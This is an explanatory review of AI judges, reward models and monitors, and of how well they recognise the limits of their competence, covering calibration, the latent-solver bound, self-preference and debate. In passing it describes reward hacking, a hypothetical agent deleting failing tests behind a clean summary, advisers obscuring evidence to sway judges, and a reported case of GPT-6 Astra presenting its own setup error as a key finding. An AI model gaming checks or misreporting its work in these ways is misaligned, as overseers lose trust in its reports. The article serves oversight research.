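# Teaching AI overseers to recognize and declare the limits of their own competence

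## What would it mean for an AI judge to know its limits?

AI models now do much of the work of evaluating other AI models. They grade answers on benchmarks, score responses during training and monitor software agents for signs of trouble. A model in any of these roles is called an *AI overseer*. A *judge* is a language model that reads an answer, or a pair of answers, and returns a verdict, such as a grade, a pass or fail, or a choice of the better answer. A *reward model* gives a response a numerical score, which training then tries to increase. A *monitor* reads a stream of outputs or actions and flags the rare one that looks harmful. These roles overlap, since many reward models today are judges whose verdicts are used as scores.

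Oversight of this kind depends on the overseer's *competence*, which is how often its verdicts are right on a given kind of task. The same judge can be reliable on school algebra and close to useless on a research-level proof, and its output looks the same in both cases. A judge that knew its limits would signal the difference with a *competence self-report*, which might be a probability, a statement such as "I cannot assess this", or a reason for declining the case. Testing for this requires no view about machine self-awareness, only a check of whether the judge errs more often when it reports lower competence.

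### What model judges decide

People began using language models as graders because the alternatives were poor. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the early work, notes that automatic metrics that count the words an output shares with a reference answer miss coherence and creativity, while human annotators are slow and expensive. The survey also separates reference-based judging, where the judge compares an answer with a correct one, from *reference-free judging*, where it has no correct answer or other trusted evidence to compare against. Most of the difficulty lies in reference-free judging, because the judge has to work out for itself what is right instead of mostly matching answers to a key.

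How competent a judge appears also depends partly on the form of the question. A judge can score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs, and the two methods do not always agree. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees them side by side. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) measured a related problem. The stronger of its two judges was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the weaker one at ranking but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring. The stronger judge had given 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the comparisons that the researchers derived from its scores were ties.

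A judge's wrong verdict distorts a published score when it is used on a benchmark, but it shapes the next model when it is used in training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, is a small-scale example. The judge receives the user's query, the finished report and a single criterion (with supporting evidence, if the criterion is factual). It returns a whole number from 0 to 4, which is divided by 4 and fed into the reward. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model under training writes several answers to each prompt, and each update makes the answers that scored above their group's average more likely. Even modest experiments use many scored answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used 25,600 to train a model of 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps.

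The *DEEPRUBRIC* prompt tells the judge to return only the score. A judge that cannot tell whether the criterion holds must still pick a number, and if it picks 2 for that reason, the effect on the reward is the same as that of a 2 for a half-met criterion.

Developers of frontier models use the same method at full scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family whose larger member has 1.6 trillion parameters, says its developers replaced conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check automatically. They used a *generative reward model*, a language model that evaluates responses against a rubric. The model being trained fills this role itself, and training improves both its judging and its answering. The developers describe the resulting scores as highly robust. Some caution is warranted when a model grades its own kind of output, because Goel and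 colleagues found in 2025 that oversight degrades when the judge is similar to the model it judges, a result that *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites.

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, describes a mix of fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. According to the report, outcome reward models give steady scores but are more vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which the trained model exploits superficial patterns that score well instead of improving. Generative reward models resist this better, but their scores are noisier.

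A judge is calibrated if a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right, which neither robustness nor low noise guarantees. Agnihotri and Kapoor examined the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 (*Kimi K3*, 2026). By their account, Kimi K3's judge writes a rubric and then ranks candidate answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. They found that none of the three reports states whether the judge's scores are calibrated, though the Kimi K2 report lists finer handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. Agnihotri and Kapoor have an interest in pointing out this gap because they have built a calibrated judge of their own, and the laboratories may have measured calibration without publishing the results. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) makes the more general criticism that developers often document these practices only in part.

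Some developers do check their judges in other ways. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, describes a screen that compares how much a judge's scores differ between answers with how much they vary when the judge rescores the same answer. If the variation on the same answer dominates, the reward carries little information. The screen catches a noisy judge with little effort, but it passes a judge that makes the same mistake every time. This is presumably why the developers treat it as preliminary and keep expert preferences as the real standard. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, relied on accuracy. Their 26-billion-parameter judge beat a 235-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench, a test for reward models. Despite that score, training a model against the judge harmed some of the model's other capabilities, and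 they needed a further round of training to recover 81% of the loss.

Monitoring poses a different problem because the failures it looks for are rare. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, and a monitor catches every harmful action but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about ten false alerts for each true one. A person reviewing these alerts would want to know which ones are well supported.

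### The assumption behind scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* is the research field that asks how to supervise AI systems whose abilities may exceed those of whoever evaluates them. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) divides the task into finding a training method under which honesty is the model's best policy, and catching a finished model when it states something false or does something bad. The underlying concern, according to the paper, is that current training from human feedback relies on a human's ability to judge whether an output is correct or valuable. When a model replaces the human, as it has for many tasks at the laboratories above, training relies on the model's ability to judge instead.

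Most proposals try to make the question easy enough for a weak judge, either by breaking it into subquestions or, in debate, by having two models argue opposite sides. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) focuses instead on restraining agents while they act. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that decomposition schemes assume someone can judge each small piece clearly and correctly. That assumption fails when the pieces remain hard. Decomposition still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but then someone has to identify which pieces are still too hard, and the judge is the obvious candidate.

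### Five reasons a verdict can be unreliable

Judges go wrong for different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Missing knowledge is the most familiar limit. A judge whose training data contained nothing about a rare drug interaction cannot tell a correct account of it from an invented one. Li and colleagues say the drawback of judging without a reference answer is that results are poor in domains where the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Giving the judge a search tool or a reference answer usually fixes this problem.

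A judge can also have all the information it needs but lack the ability to reason through it. For example, it can have every definition and every line of a proof and still miss that line 40 does not follow from line 39. Longer reasoning, a calculator or several attempts can help, but when they aren't enough, the case needs a stronger judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues created a simple version of this situation by giving a calculator to the model defending an answer but not to the judge.

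Suppose a monitor sees an agent's closing summary but not the commands the agent ran. A clean run and a run in which the agent deleted the failing tests can end in identical summaries. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same input, it must be wrong about one of the two runs, however intelligent it is, because the evidence that would distinguish them is missing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* develops a formal theory of such limits, covering what oversight cannot certify whatever the gap between overseer and model. The paper contrasts this with studies of how oversight degrades as that gap widens. The best the monitor can do is report a confidence that matches how often such summaries come from clean runs. If one in five hides a deleted test, the right confidence for "clean" is 0.8, and only access to the command log can improve on it.

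Sometimes a judge has no clear standard to apply. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming. Human experts disagree about such things, so an answer key would only record somebody's opinion. An unclear standard can also make a sound judge look bad. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, much of the judge's apparent inaccuracy came from a mismatch between the goal it had read and the hand-written reward the researchers scored it against. Its preferences were reasonable under the stated goal. A standard can also be clear but incomplete. Raj and colleagues trained a model on automatically checkable tasks whose rewards did not require an answer in the user's language. The share of questions in Indian languages that it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, even though the checkers had applied their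 criteria correctly. More effort from a judge cannot fix an unclear or incomplete standard, because a person has to decide what counts as good.

The last reason is that a judge with adequate knowledge, ability and evidence may still be misled by text that favours the wrong conclusion. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recalls experiments from 2023 on *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer and a judge asks questions. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found something similar with a model as judge. They measured how much more an adviser gains by defending the true answer than by defending the false one, and found that this advantage was smaller when the judge could question the adviser than when the judge heard no adviser. The test was small, using 100 school-level mathematics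 questions and one judge model, GPT-4o mini, which is now long outdated. But *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that judges working without a reference answer share a blind spot for plausible wrong answers, and that a bigger judge or a more varied panel does not remove it when checking an answer is harder than producing a plausible one. Training makes the problem worse because it selects for whatever the judge accepts.

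Extra effort can fix some failures of reasoning, and extra information can fill gaps in knowledge or evidence, but neither supplies a standard that nobody has settled. If a persuasive adviser has swayed the judge, more information from that adviser may do harm. A self-report would therefore be more useful if it gave a reason instead of only a number, because "I need the log" and "the instructions do not say what counts as a pass" call for different responses. Self-reporting is hardest for a misled judge, since whatever misled it about the answer has probably raised its confidence too.

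### A thousand verdicts

Most research on the subject nonetheless uses the judge's *confidence*, the probability it gives that its own verdict is right. We can define the standard measures with a made-up example in which a judge gives 1,000 verdicts at three levels of confidence, and someone checks them all against an answer key.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Errors | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
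| 0.95 | 600 | 30 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 250 | 60 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 150 | 70 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The judge makes 160 errors, an overall error rate of 16%. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that turn out right. The judge is perfectly calibrated in the top band and slightly overconfident in the lower two. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each band weighted by its size. Here it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.067, or 0.02. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured an ECE of 0.074 for their calibrated judge during training and 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same language model.

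*Discrimination* is how well a judge's confidence scores separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the two groups at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The judge in the table has an AUROC of 0.78.

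The *Brier score* is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if wrong) over all cases. Lower is better, and this judge scores 0.1125. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a judge gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. This also makes such rules candidates for training rewards.

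Confidence is useful because the judge or its operator can act on it. *Abstention* means declining to give a verdict, and *escalation* means passing the declined case to a stronger judge or a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which the judge still gives a verdict, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those verdicts. If an operator accepts only the top band, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 5%. Accepting the middle band as well raises coverage to 85% and selective risk to 10.6%.

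The strict rule sends 400 cases to a second reviewer. These include 130 of the judge's 160 errors but also 270 correct verdicts, so the reviewer spends two thirds of the time confirming what the judge already got right. Sending the cases on helps only if the reviewer is better than the judge.

These figures also hold only for cases like the thousand in the sample. When the cases an overseer meets in use differ from those it was tested on, which is called a *distribution shift*, its confidence can stop matching its accuracy. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems to adjust their judge's probabilities. On problems that the model being trained mostly failed, the judge's average confidence that an answer was correct was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

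### Why calibration is not enough

A judge that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every verdict and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but it cannot flag hard cases. Any confidence threshold an operator sets will accept either every verdict, with a 40% error rate, or none. The judge's AUROC is 0.5. Agnihotri and Kapoor refused to let ECE decide their comparisons because a predictor that always states the average success rate gets a perfect ECE.

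The same trick works on the judge in the table. Its verdicts are right 84% of the time, so replacing every confidence with 0.84 improves the ECE from 0.02 to 0, even though the confidences no longer give any information about which verdicts to distrust. The Brier score worsens because of this loss, rising from 0.1125 to 0.134.

A second judge, like the constant judge, is right on 600 cases in 1,000, but its confidence varies. It gives 250 verdicts at 0.90 confidence, with 25 errors, and 750 at 0.50, with 375 errors. Both judges have an ECE of 0, but an operator can keep the second judge's 250 confident verdicts at a 10% error rate and escalate the rest. The second judge is the more useful overseer because its confidence shows which 750 cases it judges no better than a coin flip.

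A judge can be accurate, just as it can be well calibrated, without being able to tell success from failure. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on 62 runs by AI agents, of which about 16% had succeeded. A standard judge was right on 73% of them, but its AUROC, which measures how well its scores separated successful runs from failed ones, was 0.50, the level expected from chance. Marking every run as a failure would have been right 84% of the time. The paper's improved judge raised accuracy to 77%, a difference of three runs, and had an AUROC of 0.485. With so few successes, both AUROC figures are rough, but neither gives any sign that the judges could tell a good run from a bad one.

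## Can a judge grade an answer it could not have produced?

Soon after researchers began using language models as judges, they noticed that the models graded mathematics badly. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Some failures of this kind occur because the judge does not know the right answer. But GPT-4 also misgraded elementary questions that it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the answers it was shown misled it.

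GPT-4 failed in only 6 of 20 trials when it reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and in 3 when it had a reference answer. The test was tiny and GPT-4 is long obsolete, but later work keeps finding that judges have trouble grading what they cannot solve and do not always use the ability they have.

### Grading as solving the problem again

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) model the link between solving and grading mathematically in *Competence, Not Accuracy*. They assume that a judge with no reference answer solves the problem itself and checks whether its answer agrees with the one it is grading. They call such a judge a *latent solver*.

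The model makes three assumptions about a question with k possible answers, one of them right. The judge reaches its own answer independently of the one it is grading, and is right with probability c. If it is wrong, it is equally likely to have chosen any of the k − 1 wrong answers. The judge gives a score of 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Chen and colleagues call c the judge's competence, but "solving accuracy" is a clearer name because c measures how often the judge solves problems, rather than how often its verdicts are right.

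The model predicts how well the judge's scores separate right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. It does not predict how well the judge's confidence distinguishes its correct verdicts from its mistakes.

The judge approves a right answer whenever its own answer is right, which happens with probability c. To approve a wrong answer, it must be wrong itself (probability 1 − c) and must also have landed on that particular wrong answer out of k − 1. So it approves wrong answers with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). When a score takes only two values, AUROC is half of one plus the difference between these two approval rates:

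AUROC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)) = ½ + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1))

A judge that solves 25% of four-option questions does no better than guessing. It approves 25% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones (0.75/3), so its AUROC is 0.5 and its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If its solving accuracy rises to 40%, it approves 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.6.

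The formula gives an AUROC above 0.5 only when c is greater than 1/k, the success rate of a random guess. Chen and colleagues call this the chance floor. The floor disappears for free-text answers, where k is effectively unlimited and two independent mistakes almost never match. AUROC then approaches (1 + c)/2, so the judge that solves 40% of questions reaches 0.7.

Chen and colleagues treat these values as upper bounds. Random noise in the scores pulls AUROC towards 0.5, and AUROC falls further if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. A solving accuracy above the floor is therefore necessary for useful scores but does not guarantee them.

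### Testing the bound

The experiments used a system that improves an AI agent by revising the *skill document* it works from, a set of advice in ordinary language. An optimizer proposes revisions, and a gate keeps a revision only if it raises the agent's score on questions with known answers. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge could replace the answer key in that gate. They had a judge score the agent's answers during real runs, but the gate still used the answer key to decide which revisions to keep, so the judge's scores could not influence which answers it saw later.

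The agent ran on Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and the main judge was the larger Claude Sonnet. Haiku also served as a second judge. The three tasks were five-option questions in research mathematics, factual questions with free-text answers, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option questions in graduate-level science. To measure c, the researchers had each judge answer the questions itself.

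| Task | Judge | Solving accuracy | Predicted maximum AUROC | Observed AUROC | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 | Within a question |
| Factual questions | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 | Within a question |
| Factual questions | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 | Within a question |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 | Across questions |
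| GPQA-Diamond | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 | Across questions |

Sonnet solved barely more research mathematics questions than it would have by guessing, and its scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Its scores did separate them on factual questions, though less well than the bound allowed. Haiku exceeded the bound by 0.10 on GPQA-Diamond.

The last column of the table suggests why. Suppose an agent answers an easy question ten times and gets it right nine times, then answers a hard question ten times and gets it right once. Without reading any answers, a judge could give 1 to every answer to the easy question and 0 to every answer to the hard one. It would approve nine of the ten right answers and one of the ten wrong ones. Its AUROC would be 0.9, yet it could not tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Comparing answers only within each question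 removes this effect. When Chen and colleagues did this for Sonnet on the factual questions, its AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.735. They could not do it for GPQA-Diamond because the agent had answered each question only once.

Question difficulty may well explain the violation, but Chen and colleagues also offer another explanation. A judge may solve a problem more easily with a candidate answer than on its own, in which case the measured c is too low and so is the bound. They therefore do not count results above the bound as a refutation, while results below it still support the model, which makes the bound hard to test. GPT-4's errors on elementary questions show that a candidate answer can also hurt a judge.

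The prediction that scores become useless near the chance floor is easier to test. Chen and colleagues repeated the measurements with four judges from other developers. These judges solved 8% to 21% of the research mathematics questions, with AUROCs from 0.31 to 0.57, and 33% to 80% of the factual questions, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.80. The two sets of questions differ in many ways besides difficulty, so comparing the judges on a single benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, is more persuasive. Three small judges solved 26% to 42% of its questions and had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.55. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-flash, solved 73% and had an AUROC of 0.76.

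All of these figures compare answers across questions, which can inflate them. The formula predicts at most about 0.67 for the two weakest solvers on the factual questions, but they scored 0.75 and 0.77. Inflation of 0.12, as measured for Sonnet, would account for both. Inflation cannot explain the poor results on GPQA-Diamond, where one judge solved 42% of the questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but had an AUROC of only 0.47.

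### Headline accuracy is a poor guide

An operator applying the chance-floor test would probably look up the judge's benchmark score. Sonnet scored 84% on GPQA-Diamond, which gives a maximum AUROC of 0.89 in the formula. But Chen and colleagues put the relevant accuracy at about 55% to 63%.

Most of the difference comes from how the benchmark treats unfinished answers. Reasoning models sometimes reach their length limit before giving an answer, mainly on questions they cannot solve. The 84% figure excludes those questions, and counting them as failures lowers Sonnet's accuracy to 62.6%. On a newer set of hard science questions, which the model was less likely to have seen in training, its accuracy was 54.7%. Memorization might explain this second drop, or the newer questions might just be harder.

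Chen and colleagues then ran the formula backwards to estimate Sonnet's solving accuracy from its observed AUROC, and got 60.2%. They present this as a separate check because it uses only the judge's grading. But the check is weaker than it appears, because question difficulty may have inflated the AUROC, which was measured on GPQA-Diamond. For Haiku, the newer questions gave 35.3% and the backwards calculation gave 69.1%, which are too far apart to settle on any figure.

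### Letting the judge decide

In a small final experiment, Chen and colleagues let judges control the gate that keeps or discards revisions. A judge passed their screen if the confidence interval for its within-question AUROC was entirely above 0.5. They compared judges with the answer key and with a random gate. A false accept keeps a revision that makes the agent worse, and a false reject discards one that makes it better.

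| Task | Gate | False accepts | False rejects | Agent's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer key | 0% | 0% | 0.908 |
| | Judge that passed | 0% | 44% | 0.825 |
| | Judge that failed | 33% | 33% | 0.842 |
| | Random | 33% | 50% | 0.875 |
| Research mathematics | Answer key | 0% | 0% | 0.363 |
| | Judge that failed | 50% | 50% | 0.238 |
| | Random | 25% | 25% | 0.350 |

Both judges that failed the screen accepted harmful revisions, and the one that passed accepted none. On research mathematics, the failing judge did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.425. It tended to score wrong answers slightly higher than correct ones, and the optimizer followed those scores.

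The final scores support the screen less. On factual questions, the judge that passed produced a slightly worse agent than the judge that failed, and the random gate beat both. The judge that passed seems to have been safe but too strict. This is tentative because each gate had only two or three runs, and the differences in final score on these questions may be noise.

### When checking is easier than solving

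A judge can often grade an answer without being able to solve the problem, contrary to what the latent solver model assumes. A judge that cannot find the factors of 8,051 can still multiply 83 by 97 and confirm that someone else has found them. Its AUROC on such questions could be 1 even though its solving accuracy is 0. It can also run a program on test inputs without knowing how to write the program, or check that one line of a proof follows from the line before without knowing how to find the proof.

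Chen and colleagues accept this and limit the model to questions with a single right answer that a judge grades without a rubric or outside evidence. They add that even there, an easy check of the units or of a boundary case can make a judge better than the model predicts. How much the premise matters in practice therefore depends on how often judges can run such a check.

The most direct way to help a judge is to give it a reference answer. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench benchmark. Human annotators marked 1,200 answers from six models as correct or incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues measured how well model judges agreed with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect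 agreement.

Without a correct reference, the judges agreed closely with the annotators only on questions they could answer themselves. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references for comparing pairs, its kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on the questions it had got wrong. The latent solver model predicts this drop. A human-written reference restored most of the lost agreement, but it should have helped little if the problem were only that answers to hard questions are harder to read and compare. With human-written references, a judge of 7 billion parameters could outperform GPT-4o without them.

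However, the reference has to be right. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, judges had a kappa of 0.69 with a human-written reference and 0.46 with none. With a deliberately wrong reference, kappa was 0.21. Wrong references also occur by accident. Krumdick and colleagues found mistakes in the result or the reasoning of 15 out of 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench. Their own questions took about an hour each to write and verify, so using human references requires the kind of effort that a judge is supposed to save.

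These results can seem to conflict with the early enthusiasm for model judges. Zheng and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But people's preferences are a poor guide to correctness on hard questions. For that reason, the benchmark *JudgeBench* tests whether judges can recognize factual and logical correctness. Krumdick and colleagues note that early judges did poorly on it.

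A judge can also do well without a reference if it has a nearly identical answer to compare against. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took a strong model's answers to difficult prompts and had another model plant one error in each. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. When the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw the original and the corrupted copy together, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for each of four kinds of error. The two texts differ in only one place, so comparing them shows the judge where to look.

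To make the comparison more realistic, Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked models to repair the corrupted answers, once with a hint about the error and once without. They kept the cases in which only the hinted repair worked, so a good judge should prefer that repair. Gemini 3 Flash, judging repairs by the smaller Qwen3-8B, did so in 87.7% of the cases that Gemini could have repaired without a hint and 72.2% of the cases that it could have repaired only with one.

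The 15.5-point gap supports the view that judging depends on solving. The 72.2% counts against the strict version, since Gemini 3 Flash usually recognized a correct repair that it had failed to find unaided. One reservation is that another model, which had a description of the planted error, decided which repairs had worked. That model agreed well with human annotators on a sample, with a kappa of 0.81.

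### Research agents

Judges do badly on long records of an agent's work, even though these records contain many small things to check. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used records from agents that search for information and write reports. They planted a single flaw in each record, either in a step of the work or in a passage of the report. Fourteen judges then scored the original and flawed versions separately, and a judge succeeded if it scored the original higher.

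The best judge succeeded on 45.7% of flaws in reasoning, 54.5% of flaws in the use of tools and 47.5% of flaws in the final report. A tie counts as a failure, so a judge that gives everything the same score gets 0%, which makes coin-flipping the wrong comparison. Qwen3-32B got 0% on the reasoning flaws. The results show that judges often miss the flaw or don't let it affect the score. The strongest judges in the test included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may do better.

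These flaws are local edits, like those that Gemini 3.1 Pro caught almost every time in side-by-side comparison. The judges of research agents had a much longer text and no clean copy to compare it with, as overseers normally do. Many of these judges could presumably have written the unflawed step themselves, but they seem to lack a way to find the flawed step among dozens of sound ones. The latent solver model does not cover this difficulty.

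Judges did better on reasoning flaws when Wang and colleagues had them score individual steps instead of whole records. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. Scoring whole records worked better for failures that no single step reveals, such as a report that gradually drifts off topic. A critic that points to the suspicious step might also help, if the judge can rely on it.

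### Mistakes that judge and model share

The latent solver formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the errors it is judging. But two models trained on similar data are likely to give the same wrong answers. Chen and colleagues account for this with ρ, the probability that the judge's own answer matches a wrong answer it is grading, which changes the formula to AUROC = ½(1 + c − ρ).

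With four options and a solving accuracy of 40%, independent errors give a ρ of 0.2 and an AUROC of 0.6. If the judge shares the model's mistakes often enough to raise ρ to 0.4, its AUROC falls to 0.5, even though it still solves 40% of the questions, compared with 25% for guessing. In the extreme case, a judge that is a copy of the model and always reaches the same answer approves everything the model writes, so its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones, however capable it is.

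Some of the results above fit this account. On factual questions, Haiku solved more than Sonnet did (63% against 57%) but was the worse judge, with an AUROC of 0.634 against 0.735. The answers came from an agent that ran on Haiku, so Haiku was grading the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Similarly, Gemini 3 Flash picked the correct repair in 72.2% of the harder cases when Qwen3-8B wrote the repairs, but in only 54.4% when it wrote them itself. However, Flash's failed repairs may have been more convincing than those of Qwen3-8B, a weaker model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger judge, did no better on Flash's repairs, at 54.6%.

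Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied shared mistakes more systematically in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are usually right, so their similarity measure subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracies would produce by chance. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would give the same answer about 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, they exceed chance by 14.7 percentage points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity of about 0.42.

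Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks still correlated at between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

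Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If the trend has continued, newer judges solve problems more accurately, but a higher ρ offsets some of the benefit, and switching to another developer's model as judge removes only part of the problem. The evidence is correlational, and Goel and colleagues note that there is no good way yet to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable.

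*Self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is the most familiar form of this problem. It is hard to measure because the judge's own answer may actually be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and they had too little data to conclude that the bias was real.

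A newer study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more advanced models were no less prone to self-preference and were sometimes more so.

The latent solver model offers a simple explanation for such a preference. A judge that grades answers by how well they agree with its own solution will give that solution top marks, including the parts it got wrong. Models can miss their own mistakes outside grading, too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran when the research group Epoch AI tried AI models on its own work. GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for the models it was testing too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

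One way to use a biased judge is to measure its biases on a few expert-labelled cases and correct for them everywhere else. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, even if the judge's biases are consistent. An evaluation that would take 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

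## Can help from stronger models take a judge past its limit?

A correct reference answer can help a judge accurately grade answers to a problem it could not have solved, but writing one usually takes an expert. Advice from a stronger model is easier to get. If the model can point to something the judge can check, the judge might reach sound verdicts on questions far beyond its own ability. But a judge that needs advice is likely to have trouble telling good advice from bad.

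### Critics, consultants and debaters

The simplest form of help is a *critique*. A second model reads the answer and reports any errors it finds, and the judge checks that report instead of the whole answer. For example, if the critic gives an input on which a 200-line program fails, the judge only has to trace the program on that input.

In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser before deciding. Researchers often make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, so that the judge cannot succeed just by trusting the adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge. The weakness of consultancy is that nobody in the conversation has a reason to mention what the adviser leaves out.

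In *debate*, two models defend opposite answers in front of the judge and attack each other's claims. The method rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In the more ambitious versions, each round also narrows the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a piece of software. The reviewing model claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coding model defends the function by tracing it on that input. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without reading the whole change. However, the judge relies on the reviewer being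 able to steer the debate to the flaw.

### Does debate beat answering alone?

Early debate experiments mostly used one reading task, in which the advisers could see a story and the judge could not. Advisers can help with such a task just by quoting the right passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used nine tasks with 128 two-option questions each. On three tasks, only the advisers saw the source article. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, everyone had the same information, so the judge's only possible disadvantage was lower ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the advisers, and four models served as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

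Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge answering alone is a fairer comparison. When the judge lacked the article, debate usually helped, though less than giving it the article would have. On text tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information, the results were mixed. Gemma 7B did better alone, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was within the noise. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse than when it answered alone.

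Some of these judges had the help they needed but could not use it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates that the strongest judge had decided wrongly on a logic task, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

They also examined what happens when the adviser picks its own side, as a deployed model would. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. In consultancy, the judges were about as easily convinced when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen rightly. Adding an opponent made them much better at catching the wrong choices, but they also rejected some right ones. These models are now old, and the study measured only accuracy, so the results don't show whether judges that couldn't follow a debate knew it.

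### More accurate, or only more certain?

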